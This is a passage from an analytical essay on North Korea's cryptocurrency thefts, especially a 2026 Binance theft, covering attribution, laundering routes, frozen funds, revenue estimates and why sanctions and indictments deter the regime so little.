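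Some of the thieves' precautions do conceal who they are. Before the Binance theft, they paid for their rehearsals through a mixer, because a payment straight from the Bybit money might have alerted the tracing firms that watch those addresses. At Drift they sent people who were not North Korean, since no exchange would knowingly have accepted a North Korean trading company as a client. In both cases they needed to hide their identity only until the theft.

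The front man who wiped his Telegram accounts may have been protecting himself more than the regime, because police can arrest someone who attends conferences in several countries much more easily than a programmer in Pyongyang.

A study by DomainTools Investigations, a security research group, offers better evidence that exposure bothers North Korea. It found that the country's hackers increasingly use separate malware and servers for different kinds of work, so that investigators who uncover one operation learn less about the others. According to The Hacker News, this is probably a response to police action and to published research on earlier attacks. If so, exposure had harmed the hackers, though the harm may have been the loss of tools and access, which a regime could want to avoid even if it cared nothing for its reputation. The finding also seems somewhat at odds with Barnhart's earlier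 suspicion that people from different hacking groups share offices and perhaps computers.

### Kim Yo Jong's answer to the FBI

North Korea has long denied such accusations, usually through its foreign ministry. After the Binance theft, Kim Yo Jong, the leader's sister and a senior ruling party official, issued the denial. Xinhua's *Senior DPRK official slams U.S. for defamation over Binance heist* (2026) dates her statement to Monday 2 November, and state media published it the next day. She said the United States was trying to brand her country a "cyber criminal state" and called the accusation a "grave political provocation".

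Kim offered no evidence of who else might have robbed Binance, but she hinted that it was the US government. She said it had announced that it would confiscate stolen cryptocurrency for a national reserve, so anyone who looked at where the recovered money ended up "may get a clue about who is behind the hacking incident". But recovering stolen money is not evidence that the US government stole it.

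Kim Yo-jong's statement was her first on hacking accusations, according to a South Korean official cited in The Korea Times' *N. Korean leader's sister blasts FBI's crypto theft probe as 'political provocation'* (2026). The official thought North Korea was taking the matter seriously because it wants other countries to see it as a "normal state". 조 (2026), in *北 김여정 “사이버범죄국 매도 말라”… 대북 제재 의제화 차단*, reports a similar interpretation. A summit of Asia-Pacific leaders was approaching and Washington was trying to revive talks with Pyongyang, so Kim may have wanted to keep cyber theft from becoming a new reason to pressure the North.

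Kim Yo Jong's denial can work without convincing the FBI, because some governments would rather not discuss the theft and a denial makes that easier. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported her statement at length and wrote only that the hackers were "allegedly" supported by North Korea. President Donald Trump had told reporters at a Halloween party, "We don't know if it's North Korea," according to Broadband Breakfast's *North Korea Denies Involvement in Binance Hack* (2026). His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said the same weekend that Trump was open to talks with Kim Jong Un. Both men spoke before the denial, so it can't explain their remarks, but it would suit a president who wanted a summit.

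### Indifferent, unable to hide, or still hoping to deny it

The regime may accept exposure because hiding its hackers' identity better would be more trouble than another accusation. This would explain why the hackers reused identities at Drift, even though they could have avoided it with fairly little effort.

The thieves may also want to stay anonymous but be unable to, because anyone can see stolen money move on a public ledger. That explains well why victims now notice thefts so quickly, but the ledger doesn't contain the thief's name. The Bybit thieves were identified partly because they used wallets connected to earlier thefts. The blockchain didn't require this, although anyone laundering billions of dollars in a hurry may find it hard to keep every theft separate. Investigators traced the Bangladesh Bank theft to North Korea without any public ledger.

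Even if exposure is unavoidable, hackers who know this and steal anyway have accepted it. It is unclear whether they would hide if they could. This matters for thefts that no public ledger records, such as the copying of secret files. If the hackers are indifferent to blame, they would take the files as openly as they took the ether; otherwise, they would try to stay anonymous.

A third possibility is that the regime still sees some value in denial. Kim Yo Jong's statement supports this, since a government indifferent to being accused would probably not have the leader's sister reply. But a press statement takes almost no effort, so it suggests only mild concern. Even if the regime expects the FBI to name it, it can go ahead with a theft and deny everything afterwards.

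It seems most likely that the hackers protect the operation until the money has moved, then leave the diplomats to deal with the accusation. This is an inference from behaviour, since no internal North Korean document that would settle the matter has become public. A single order from the Reconnaissance General Bureau telling its hackers to avoid attribution at all costs would count heavily against it.

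### Spies and hidden employees

North Korea has much more reason to stay hidden when it needs continued access. In 2025 the security company ESET tracked North Korean hackers who had attacked three defence companies in Central and Southeastern Europe, some of them involved in developing drones. Help Net Security reports that the hackers sent fake job offers with a PDF reader containing malware, much the same bait the thieves used. But a spy inside a drone maker can keep copying new designs until someone notices him. If the company finds him after a week, he keeps what he has already copied but loses access to later designs.

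ESET's three companies come from operations that researchers discovered. Nobody outside North Korea can say how many others are still running, and the successful ones would be the least likely to appear in a security firm's report.

North Korea's IT workers depend on secrecy even more. They get remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities and send most of their pay home. Accomplices in the United States run "laptop farms", where they receive the company's computers and install software that lets the workers use them from abroad, so the employer sees a connection from an American house.

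Gerut (2026) describes one such scheme in *North Korean operatives stole $2 billion last year*. Erick Ntekereze Prince, a New Yorker with a recruiting firm, took part from June 2020 to August 2024 and kept company laptops at his home. US prosecutors say the scheme obtained work from 64 American companies, which paid more than $943,069 in salaries, an average of about $15,000 each. In May 2026 a court sentenced Prince to 18 months in prison. Two North Koreans charged in the case remain at large.

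Suppose a worker earns $5,000 a month and has a 10 per cent chance each month of being found out. He will keep the job for ten months on average and earn about $50,000. If he cuts the monthly risk to 5 per cent, he will earn about $100,000. Better concealment earns him more money, whereas the Binance thieves had no such reason to keep hiding once the last transfer had gone through.

The IT workers also bring in far less than the thieves. Gerut cites a UN estimate that they earn a combined $250 million to $600 million a year. At that rate, they would need 10 to 25 years to match what the thieves took from Binance in one evening, before subtracting any frozen funds. Some workers also pass information to the hackers, risking a steady salary for a share of a much larger sum.

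Each worker has to hide their identity, but the scheme itself does not need to be secret. American officials have publicised it for years, and courts have sent at least nine Americans to prison since 2025 for helping with it. CrowdStrike still identified 45 of these operations in March 2026, up from 33 a year earlier. According to research by IBM and the security firm Flare, the workers expect to lose each job eventually, so they keep applying for others under new names.

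## How much of the stolen money North Korea keeps

Thieves who rob an exchange get cryptocurrency. Anyone selling North Korea fuel or machine parts would have good reason to refuse coins that the FBI had listed as stolen, so someone has to convert them into ordinary money first. The thieves lose some of the money to freezes, fees and brokers during the conversion.

Investigators can count how much is stolen and how much companies freeze, but they can't see how much cash reaches Pyongyang. Every figure for what the regime keeps is therefore either an upper limit or a guess.

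### From stolen coins to cash

As they did after the Bybit theft, the launderers first buy ether with any coins that a company can freeze, and then usually exchange the ether for bitcoin.

Ether and bitcoin are on separate blockchains, so the launderers need an intermediary to swap one for the other. They often use THORChain, a network of independently operated computers that holds pools of both coins. A user sends ether to an address the network controls and receives bitcoin from the pool, with no identity check. Chainalysis and Elliptic estimate that more than $600 million of the Binance money had passed through THORChain by late November, according to AsiaOne's *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul* (2026). Elliptic cautioned that this may count some of the money more than once. TRM Labs thinks THORChain earned as much as $1 million in fees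 from these swaps. If both estimates are right, the launderers paid less than 0.2 per cent in fees.

The FBI had asked THORChain's operators to block the thieves' addresses. Chad Barraford, a co-founder, said in a video that 98 per cent of trading on the network served people's financial freedom, and that criminals would go elsewhere if it closed. They probably would, but they might have to use a smaller, slower or more expensive service.

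The launderers have also put $342 million through a coinjoin service, which combines bitcoin from several people in one transaction. If ten people each put in one bitcoin and each get one back at a new address, an investigator following a stolen coin can't tell from the ledger which of the ten addresses received it. This works less well for large sums, because a thief who supplies nine of the ten coins also owns nine of the ten new addresses.

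North Korea's launderers also move money in unusually small amounts. Chainalysis found that they sent more than 60 per cent of it in transfers below $500,000, while other thieves mostly sent more than $1 million at a time, according to The Korea Herald. It takes 7,000 transfers of $500,000 to move $3.5 billion, and the launderers have to repeat that at every step, so they almost certainly use software.

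The launderers' last step is to find someone who will pay cash. Large exchanges check their customers' identities and freeze stolen deposits. The launderers therefore turn to over-the-counter brokers, who buy coins privately, as TRM Labs' head of policy, Ari Redbord, told CoinDesk (2025). TRM's *North Korea and the Industrialization of Cryptocurrency Theft* describes a common route from ether to bitcoin, then to Tether's dollar coins on the Tron blockchain, and finally to a network of Chinese brokers and launderers. Using Tether's coins seems odd because the company can freeze them, but presumably the brokers want dollars and the launderers hope that by then nobody will recognise the money.

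After that, the blockchain helps investigators little. *North Korea turns to crime networks, mules to launder stolen crypto* (2026), from the London defence think tank RUSI, notes that the proceeds can pass through organised crime groups, human intermediaries and cash, so investigators have to trace them through ordinary criminal networks.

Large exchanges may not have kept all the money out. The Asia Business Daily's *Evidence Suggests Binance Involved in Laundering Over 1 Trillion Won* reports a claim that about 1.3 trillion won (roughly $900 million) of the ether stolen from Bybit ended up in five Binance accounts. The head of the tracing firm ChainArgos argued that nothing else at the time could explain the accounts' trading volume. But nobody has confirmed who owned them, and independent traders who bought the ether from THORChain and resold it at Binance would have produced much the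 same pattern.

### About 45 days, if the sum is small enough

Chainalysis has found that North Korea's launderers typically take about 45 days to launder stolen money. According to The Hacker News, they spend the first five days making the money harder to trace to the theft, using mixers and DeFi services, which are programs that let people trade or borrow without a company in the middle. From day 6 to day 10, they move it to exchanges, more mixers and bridges. Between days 20 and 45, they use services that can convert it into ordinary currency.

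The Binance money seems to be moving more slowly. On 26 November, four weeks after the theft, the launderers were still increasing their use of THORChain and the coinjoin service, and Elliptic said the launderers would need other services before they could cash out. Redbord thought the laundering might take months or even years. The 45-day pattern comes from smaller thefts, and a broker who can supply $5 million in cash may not be able to supply a hundred times as much.

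Chainalysis singled out Huione Group among the services the launderers have used. The Cambodian business included a payment company, a cryptocurrency service and an online marketplace for illicit goods. In October 2025 the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network accused Huione of laundering money for the Lazarus Group and cut it off from American banks through *Imposition of Special Measure Regarding Huione Group as a Foreign Financial Institution* (2025).

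Huione laundered $4 billion between 2021 and early 2025, and FinCEN traced $37 million of it, less than 1 per cent, to North Korea. Some reports overstate this connection, and the Korea Herald describes the full $4 billion as the proceeds of North Korean thefts. FinCEN's figure is a minimum and the true one could be much higher, but the published evidence doesn't show that Huione handled most of North Korea's money. Closing one such business may not achieve much anyway. In June 2026 FinCEN proposed extending the ban to H-Pay Service and any other successor, because it believed Huione was trying to evade it.

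### Why so much of the Binance money froze

Tether and Circle freeze their dollar-pegged coins by adding an address to a list of blocked addresses, which the coin's program checks before each transfer.

Tether froze $971.1 million of its coins 37 minutes after the thieves took most of the money, and Circle froze $823 million three minutes later, according to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026), which relies on TRM Labs. Redbord said about $2.4 billion was frozen within roughly the first hour, according to EconoTimes' *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds* (2026). By 23 November, more than $2.9 billion had been frozen, seized or returned, according to a US Justice Department statement in Texas Border Business' *U.S. Seeks to Recover Over $1B Stolen by North Korea*.

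These counts may not cover exactly the same coins, but if they are comparable, companies had stopped about four-fifths of the eventual total within an hour, two days before the FBI named North Korea. They needed to know only that the coins were stolen, not who stole them. The accusation probably helped more later, when the FBI published the thieves' addresses and prosecutors went to court.

A quick response would not have helped much if the thieves had taken different coins. Binance's hot wallets held many dollar coins because an exchange needs them for customers who withdraw dollars. The Bybit thieves emptied a wallet of ether and closely related tokens. At Ronin, the thieves took 25.5 million USDC, only about 4 per cent of the total, so Circle could have saved very little even with an immediate alarm.

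TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*, published the day after the Binance theft, put the frozen money at nearly $2.7 billion and said the thieves still held $2.4 billion in coins with no issuer to freeze them. The $2.4 billion matches the 18,270 bitcoin and more than 420,000 ether that Novaknown lists. Together the two sums account for only $5.1 billion of the $6.36 billion that TRM says the thieves took. Some of the remaining $1.3 billion was probably in smaller coins, such as the XRP that left in the opening minutes, or had already passed to other traders in swaps.

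Given these figures, a thief would do better to take bitcoin and ether first. He could also swap the dollar coins immediately, but would struggle to sell $1.8 billion of them in 37 minutes without accepting a very poor price.

### What the victims got back

The table gives the best available figures for each theft. They aren't strictly comparable, because some of this money has gone back to the victim and some is only frozen.

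| Theft | Sum taken | Frozen, seized or returned | Share | Most the thieves could have kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh Bank, 2016 | $81 million | About $14 million | 17% | $67 million |
| Ronin, 2022 | $620 million | About $36 million | 6% | $584 million |
| Bybit, 2025 | $1.5 billion | About $45 million by early March 2025 | 3% | $1.45 billion |
| KelpDAO, 2026 | $292 million | About $75 million | 26% | $217 million |
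| Binance, 2026 | $6.3 billion | More than $2.9 billion | 46% | $3.4 billion |

Bangladesh's $14 million leaves out the $20 million payment to Sri Lanka, which came back before anyone could collect it.

In September 2022 Chainalysis announced that it had helped American authorities seize more than $30 million of the Ronin money. Ether had lost about half its value since the theft, so Chainalysis estimated that the seizure recovered roughly 10 per cent of the stolen coins. Norway's economic crime police seized nearly $6 million more in February 2023.

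Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said in early March 2025 that about 3 per cent of the stolen money was frozen, 77 per cent was still traceable and 20 per cent had "gone dark". Tracing the money helped Bybit little, because nobody could stop the launderers from moving it. Within a month of the theft they had turned 86.29 per cent of the ether into bitcoin, according to the *DPRK Crypto Threats Report*.

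KelpDAO lost $292 million on 18 April 2026, seventeen days after the Drift theft. Some of the money was on Arbitrum, a network that processes Ethereum transactions more cheaply and whose security council has emergency powers. ABC Money's *North Korea Has Stolen More Crypto in 18 Months Than Most Nations* (2026), which is not a specialist publication, reports that Arbitrum froze $75 million and that the thieves rerouted the rest almost at once. The council also helped freeze some of the Binance money. Some networks' managers may therefore be able to freeze even a coin without an issuer, if the thief leaves it on their network.

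The share of stolen money frozen has not risen steadily over the years, and it was lowest at Bybit. Although companies froze nearly half the Binance money, the thieves may still have kept more than twice the value of the whole Bybit theft.

### From frozen to returned

If an issuer returns frozen coins to Binance without legal authority, another claimant could sue the issuer, so the larger sums have to go through the courts.

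In November the Justice Department obtained court approval to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion of the Binance money, according to The Korea Times' *US obtains court approval to seize, restrain over $1.2 bil*. On 23 November the department filed a civil claim to forfeit more than $1.1 billion in USDC that it had already restrained. In a civil forfeiture, the government sues for the property itself and doesn't have to convict the thief. Anyone who claims to own the coins can contest the forfeiture. Binance has an obvious reason to do so, but North Korea would have to admit that it held the coins.

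Binance also obtained a worldwide freezing order for $6.5 billion from the courts of Abu Dhabi Global Market, the financial centre where it is mainly regulated. The order can bind companies and people who care about obeying a court, but it can't move bitcoin whose private keys are in North Korea.

Binance recovered the first of its stolen money in early December, less than half of one per cent of what it had lost. Jeong, in *Binance claws back first slice of $6.3 billion it lost*, reports that the exchange received $27.8 million in USD1, a dollar stablecoin associated with the Trump family's cryptocurrency venture. BitGo, which issues USD1, used a function that moves frozen coins without the holder's consent. Coin Insider's *$27.82M in Frozen USD1 Linked to Binance Hack Moves* notes that these coins had already been counted as frozen, so the transfer didn't reduce what the thieves still had.

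How long this takes matters little to the thieves, because they could no longer use the coins once the issuers froze them.

### Adding up the thefts

Chainalysis attributes $2.02 billion of thefts in 2025 to North Korea and at least $6.75 billion in total up to early December of that year. TRM Labs puts the total since 2017 at $12.8 billion, including $7.4 billion in 2026. Most of the difference comes from the Binance theft, which happened after the period Chainalysis's total covers.

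But the firms also disagree about the earlier years. Excluding 2026, TRM's total is $5.4 billion, about $1.35 billion less than Chainalysis's. This is consistent with TRM Labs' *The Bybit Hack*, which put the total at more than $5 billion soon after that theft.

TRM probably attributes fewer thefts to North Korea than Chainalysis does. Its total covers 100 incidents in almost ten years, while Chainalysis counted 47 in 2024 alone, according to CoinGeek's *North Korean hackers stole two-thirds of crypto in 2026*. The totals may also start in different years. The Record's *Over $3.4 billion in crypto stolen throughout 2025* describes Chainalysis's as starting in 2022, but a later start should make it smaller than TRM's, so it can't explain the difference. Adding TRM's figure for 2026 to Chainalysis's for the earlier years gives $14.15 billion, so the total is probably between $13 billion and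 $14 billion.

TRM's figure for 2026 fits its other counts reasonably well. TRM attributed about $643 million in thefts to North Korea in the first half of the year, nearly all of it from Drift and KelpDAO. Adding the Binance theft brings the total to about $7 billion, which leaves $400 million for other thefts between July and October. TRM lists the exchange Bitget among North Korea's five largest victims, and subtracting the other four victims' losses suggests that Bitget lost about $300 million.

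None of these totals covers all of North Korea's criminal income. TRM's count for the first half of 2026 left out phishing, fraud and the pay of IT workers. The Justice Department says one campaign, called FaceStealer, used deepfake videos and fraudulent online meetings to steal more than $400 million in 18 months. It isn't clear how much of that any of the totals include.

### Stolen value and spendable cash

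The totals value each coin at its price around the time of the theft. If bitcoin fell by a fifth before the Bybit thieves sold theirs, they would lose nearly $300 million even if no one froze any of it. They would gain if the price rose. Brokers also charge for the risk of handling stolen money, and large, hurried swaps get poor prices.

Taylor Monahan, the researcher who alerted Tether to the Binance theft, has estimated these costs. She attributed about $1.8 billion to North Korea from a group of thefts that included Bybit. If the hackers lost 15 per cent to freezes, fees and brokers, they would still have more than $1.5 billion, she told CryptoSlate (*North Korea's hackers could have laundered as much as $1.5 billion*). She called the 15 per cent optimistic, meaning she suspected they had lost less. Her estimate is an informed guess, since the brokers' accounts are not public.

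In the Binance case, freezes alone have cost the thieves three times that proportion. If, for illustration, brokers, fees and bad prices take 10 to 30 per cent of the remaining $3.4 billion, the regime will end up with between $2.4 billion and $3.1 billion. Further freezes would reduce that amount. Even the lower figure is far more than the Bybit thieves took, and months of work by a small team of hackers must have cost very little in comparison. Redbord told Reuters that the thieves needed to cash out only a fraction for the theft to be worthwhile.

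Freezing stolen funds therefore reduces the profit from theft but doesn't eliminate it. If companies froze 95 per cent of a theft the size of Binance's, the thieves would still have more than $300 million.

### What the money pays for

American officials say the thefts fund North Korea's weapons. M. Scott Proctor, a senior Justice Department official, said in November that the government "bankrolls its rogue regime and illicit weapons program through cryptocurrency theft". He did not say how much of the weapons programme the stolen money pays for.

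The claim that theft pays for half of North Korea's missile programme goes back to Anne Neuberger, then a deputy national security adviser at the White House. In 2022 she estimated that cyber operations provided up to a third of the programme's money, and in May 2023 she raised this to about half. She didn't publish a calculation. In March 2024 the UN panel of experts reported estimates from two governments it did not name. One estimated that cyberattacks brought in about half of North Korea's foreign currency, and the other that they paid for 40 per cent of its programmes for weapons of mass destruction. People easily confuse the two estimates of about half, but Neuberger's is a share of the missile programme's funding and the one in the UN report is a share of all the country's foreign currency income.

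Outsiders can't check the estimates without knowing what the weapons cost, which North Korea doesn't disclose. The estimates could still be roughly right, since intelligence agencies may know things they can't publish. But the figures predate the Bybit and Binance thefts, so they don't reflect what the country earns now. The Binance theft was equal to about a sixth of North Korea's estimated annual economic output, according to AsiaOne, so the part that wasn't frozen was equal to about 9 per cent of that output.

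Another problem with any percentage of this kind is that it depends on which income is matched with which expense. If the regime earned $1 billion from theft and $1 billion from smuggled coal, and spent $1 billion on missiles and $1 billion on fuel and food, an accountant could say that theft paid for all of the missiles or for none of them.

Stolen money very likely helps the weapons programme, because it gives the regime more to spend and missiles are among its priorities. Foreign currency is especially useful for buying parts that North Korea can't make. But the public tracing stops at the brokers, well before anyone buys a part. If the thefts ended, Kim Jong Un might well cut spending on something other than missiles.

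## Why being named adds so little punishment

North Korea may keep more than $2 billion from the Binance theft, even after freezes and brokers' fees. An accusation would deter the regime from another such theft only if it led to a comparable loss.

In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker treated criminals as people who weigh what they expect to gain against the chance of punishment and its severity. For a state that steals, the same reasoning gives this sum:

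expected gain = (chance of success × money kept) − cost of the operation − (chance of being named × marginal penalty)

"Money kept" is what remains after freezes and laundering fees. The marginal penalty is the punishment an operation adds to what the state already suffers. George Stigler, another economist, explained in 1970 that only this addition matters, because a thief who will lose his hand for taking five dollars may as well take five thousand.

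### The sum for Binance

TRM Labs counted $6.36 billion taken and, a day later, nearly $2.7 billion frozen. The other inputs are assumptions that the campaign against Binance had a 50 per cent chance of success and cost $100 million, and that fees and poor prices take either 10 or 40 per cent of the unfrozen money.

| Billions of dollars | Fees of 10% | Fees of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Taken | 6.36 | 6.36 |
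| Left after freezes | 3.66 | 3.66 |
| Kept after fees | 3.29 | 2.20 |
| Multiplied by a 50% chance of success | 1.65 | 1.10 |
| Expected gain after costs, before any penalty | 1.55 | 1.00 |

If the FBI is certain to name North Korea, the added penalty has to be $1 billion to $1.55 billion to cancel the gain. With only an even chance of identification, it would have to be twice as large.

The assumed cost is almost certainly too high. South Korea's military estimates that the North's entire cyber force has about 8,400 people, according to CNA's *How hacking became a key weapon for sanctions-hit North Korea*. At an assumed $10,000 each, the whole force would cost $84 million a year, and the group blamed for Binance may have only a dozen members. The 50 per cent chance of success is also a guess, but even at 10 per cent the regime could still expect to make between $120 million and $230 million.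 Later freezes brought the total above $2.9 billion, which lowers the bottom row of the table by less than $0.1 billion.

This calculation helps show how far current penalties are from deterring the thefts. Kim Jong Un presumably doesn't make it, and he may care about things that are hard to value in dollars, such as a summit with an American president.

The formula also explains why faster accusations have achieved so little. The United States now accuses North Korea within days, so the hackers can be almost certain of being named. But even if they were completely certain, the expected punishment would be close to zero if the penalty were close to zero. Speed isn't part of the formula. It helps mainly by getting the thieves' addresses to exchanges sooner, which reduces how much money they keep.

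### What a trading state would lose

Kelly puts the country's exports last year at about $470 million in *Why hacking became North Korea's favourite sport*. Lee Ho-ryung of the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses told CNA they were $420 million to $430 million. Even if every foreign customer stopped buying for a year, the lost revenue would be less than half of the $1 billion.

If a state with equally good hackers exported $200 billion a year, and other countries responded to its theft by refusing 2 per cent of those exports for a year, they would turn away $4 billion worth.

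| | North Korea | Imagined trading state |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly exports | $0.47 billion | $200 billion |
| Exports lost | $9.4 million | $4 billion |
| Expected gain before the penalty | $1 billion to $1.55 billion | $1 billion to $1.55 billion |
| Result after the penalty | A gain of about $0.99 billion to $1.54 billion | A loss of about $2.45 billion to $3 billion |

Losing only 0.5 to 0.8 per cent of a year's exports would cancel the trading state's gain from the theft, so even a fairly mild response would make the theft a mistake. Joseph Nye's *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017) makes the general point that economic ties can restrain a state from attacking its partners, but North Korea has few such ties.

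The trading state would lose somewhat less than these figures, because an exporter that loses a sale also saves the cost of making the goods and may find another buyer. North Korea has more to lose than its recorded exports, which leave out smuggling and probably most of its arms sales.

A state with a lot to lose isn't guaranteed to be punished either. In July 2021 the United States and its allies blamed China's Ministry of State Security for a mass break-in at Microsoft Exchange email servers, but they imposed no sanctions on China in response. Any serious trade measure would also have hurt China's customers and suppliers. The imagined state would be deterred only if it believed other countries would accept some damage to their own economies to punish it.

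### Penalties already in use

The UN had banned most of North Korea's legal exports by the end of 2017, so the Security Council can't threaten to ban them again after a theft. The existing bans also give it little leverage over hacking, because it imposed them over nuclear weapons and missiles. Thomas Schelling observed in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat works only if the other side believes it can avoid the punishment by complying. North Korea has no reason to expect the Council to lift its ban on coal exports if the hackers stop stealing.

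The US Treasury usually responds by adding names to its sanctions list, which blocks anything those named own in the United States. On 28 October 2026, the day before the Binance theft, the Treasury listed ten people and a firm called the First Financial and Technical Development Center over schemes that place North Korean IT workers in foreign companies, according to a Reuters report in The Korea Times, *US sanctions N. Korean network accused of defrauding businesses* (2026). The ten were North Koreans and Russians, according to CBS News' *Treasury sanctions 10 North Koreans and Russians over IT worker fraud scheme*. The European Union and Australia had announced their own North Korea sanctions that month.

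The timing doesn't show that the listings failed to deter the thieves, because the thieves had been inside Binance since September and weren't the people listed. The Treasury's record over a longer period is better evidence. In November 2025 the Treasury listed eight people and two entities for laundering money from cybercrime and IT work, and in March 2026 it listed six more people and two more entities. The March release, *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses*, says the IT schemes raised nearly $800 million in 2024. That is more than the top of the UN's range for the workers' yearly earnings, and the schemes were still running in October.

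A programmer in Pyongyang who has no American bank account loses almost nothing when the US Treasury adds him to its sanctions list. A Russian who helps him find work may lose access to foreign banks, so the listings probably scare people who help the hackers more than the hackers themselves.

### Hackers out of reach

Criminal charges have the same limitation. The two charges against Park Jin Hyok in 2018 carry a combined maximum of 25 years in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The 2020 indictment, unsealed in February 2021, accused Park and two co-defendants of conspiring to steal and extort more than $1.3 billion. None of the three has appeared in an American court.

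Ari Redbord of TRM Labs said North Korean hackers "care a lot less about getting caught because no one's going to jail", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *US President Trump Says Binance Claims To Have Hack*. He added that the hackers would never be extradited.

He is very likely right about anyone who stays in North Korea, but the country's citizens abroad are less safe. In March 2021 Malaysia extradited a North Korean businessman, Mun Chol Myong, to the United States on money-laundering charges. North Korea broke off diplomatic relations with Malaysia in response, which suggests that extraditions bother it much more than press releases do. Courts can also punish foreign accomplices. In September 2021 an American judge sentenced Ghaleb Alaumary, a Canadian-American who had laundered money for the hackers and other clients, to nearly twelve years in prison.

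Charges may make it harder for the regime to post hackers abroad, as it once posted Park to Dalian. That inconvenience is worth imposing, but it is hard to value at anything near $1 billion.

### The Security Council after Russia's veto

The UN's panel of experts on North Korea investigated breaches of the sanctions and published its findings, including some of the early estimates of how much the hackers had stolen. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate, although thirteen of the Security Council's fifteen members voted for it and China abstained. The panel closed at the end of April.

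The veto left the sanctions in force but removed the investigators, whose reports carried the UN's authority and whom Russia and China had helped appoint. In October 2024, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team took over their work outside the UN.

The team can publish evidence but can't impose sanctions or require any other country to act. The old panel couldn't impose sanctions either, so its loss explains less than it may seem to. The bigger obstacle is that any of the Council's five permanent members can block a new measure. In May 2022, two months after the Ronin theft, Russia and China vetoed an American draft resolution that would have cut North Korea's oil imports and frozen the Lazarus Group's assets worldwide. The Council hasn't added any sanctions on North Korea since December 2017.

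In October 2025 the monitoring team reported that TraderTraitor had stolen about $2.6 billion since January 2024, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Global action needed against North Korean hacking* (2026). A year later, if the FBI is right, the same operation stole more than twice that amount in one evening.

### Cover from China and Russia

China could impose a penalty large enough to cancel the gain from the thefts. The Korea JoongAng Daily puts North Korea's trade with China at $2.27 billion in the first nine months of 2026. North Korea exports less than $500 million a year worldwide, so most of that trade must be imports. Losing them would do much more damage than one would expect from the export figures, because many factories and farms depend on Chinese supplies.

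Beijing has shown no sign of wanting to do this over stolen cryptocurrency. It probably worries more about a collapse on its border than about losses at foreign exchanges. Nick Carlsen, an investigator at TRM Labs, says North Korea launders its stolen coins in China with help from Chinese criminal organisations, according to The Korea Times' *North Korea's crypto heists threaten global security* (2026). The public evidence doesn't show that the Chinese government takes part, but it polices its financial system so closely that it could presumably make this laundering much harder.

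Russia has even less reason to punish North Korea, which has sent it weapons and soldiers for the war in Ukraine. The two countries signed a mutual defence treaty in June 2024. Lee (2026), in *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say*, reports an estimate that North Korea has earned $22 billion from the war. This is hard to reconcile with the claim in The Straits Times that hacking income is now worth far more than the relationship with Russia, since TRM counts only $12.8 billion stolen since 2017. Both could be partly true if Russia mostly provides oil, food and technology, while the hackers bring in money that North Korea can spend anywhere.

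If the estimate is even roughly correct, North Korea has far more to lose than its $470 million in exports. But only Russia can cut off the income it provides, and it needs North Korea's shells.

### Nuclear weapons and the wish for talks

Governments are unlikely to bomb even an unarmed country for robbing a cryptocurrency exchange, and they have strong reasons not to attack North Korea. It has tested nuclear weapons six times, its artillery can reach Seoul, and the United States has 28,500 troops in South Korea.

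The weapons probably matter more for milder kinds of force. For example, the US Navy could stop tankers that smuggle oil to North Korea, and the cost might run to hundreds of millions of dollars. But any exchange of fire would involve a nuclear-armed state. Some observers also told The Straits Times that conflicts in the Middle East and competition with China and Russia had reduced Washington's capacity to deal with the Korean peninsula.

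Donald Trump also wants to meet Kim Jong Un again, although earlier in October he played down the chance of a meeting in November. On 30 October, the day after the theft, reporters asked him whether North Korea was responsible. "We don't know. We're looking at that," he replied, according to Business Standard's *US probing possible North Korean link to $6.3 bn Binance hack*. The next day he said the United States would talk to North Korea if investigators found it was responsible, according to The Korea Times' *Trump says US will talk to N. Korea* (2026).

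The FBI accused North Korea that same Saturday. Yeni Safak's *FBI* (2026) presents Trump's doubts as a response to the accusation, while Financial Express reports that the FBI's statement came after them. If Trump spoke second, he publicly undercut his own investigators. In either case, he offered to talk when asked about the largest known theft in history.

In her denial, Kim Yo Jong said North Korea would "reconsider" certain issues because of America's hostile attitude, but she didn't specify which ones. This hinted at her leverage, since a president hoping for a summit would wonder whether it was one of them.

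Business Standard also points out that Trump has ties to the victim. Binance helped develop a stablecoin for a company he co-founded with his sons, and in 2025 he pardoned Changpeng Zhao, Binance's co-founder. These ties might make him angrier about the theft, or more eager to reassure Binance's customers.

### The response since the theft

The State Department was only slightly firmer than the president. On 3 November, a spokesperson called North Korean cybercrime "a global problem" and said the United States worked with other countries to disrupt it, according to The Korea Times' *US reiterates concerns over N. Korean cybercrime following Kim Yo-jong's denial* (2026). Four days later, the department urged governments to enforce existing UN sanctions and called coordinated national sanctions a strong tool, but announced no sanctions of its own, according to The Korea Times' *US calls for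 coordinated action against N. Korean cyber threats* (2026).

South Korea was also hesitant. Its unification ministry said on 5 November that it had not begun discussing sanctions because it had not fully established what had happened. The foreign ministry said it was reviewing possible measures. Korea JoongAng Daily reported that the foreign ministry had proposed cyber sanctions in October, after a North Korean landmine injured South Korean soldiers, but that the unification minister objected and the government dropped the idea. President Lee Jae Myung, like Trump, has been trying to restart talks with the North.

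By early December, neither country appears to have imposed new sanctions on the North Korean state over the theft.

American prosecutors and investigators responded by going after the money, as with the civil claim to the frozen coins. In the Justice Department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026), a Secret Service official said his investigators had helped freeze stolen funds within minutes of the hack.

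In the formula, freezing stolen funds reduces the money kept but doesn't change the marginal penalty. Scholars call this deterrence by denial, as opposed to deterrence by punishment. Its advantage is that it doesn't require persuading Russia or China. But on the assumptions used above, companies and governments would need to freeze about 95 to 97 per cent of a theft the size of Binance's to eliminate the expected gain, and they froze less than half. Exchanges could also eliminate the expected gain by cutting the hackers' chance of success to between 3 and 5 per cent.

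### Sanctions that nobody fully enforces

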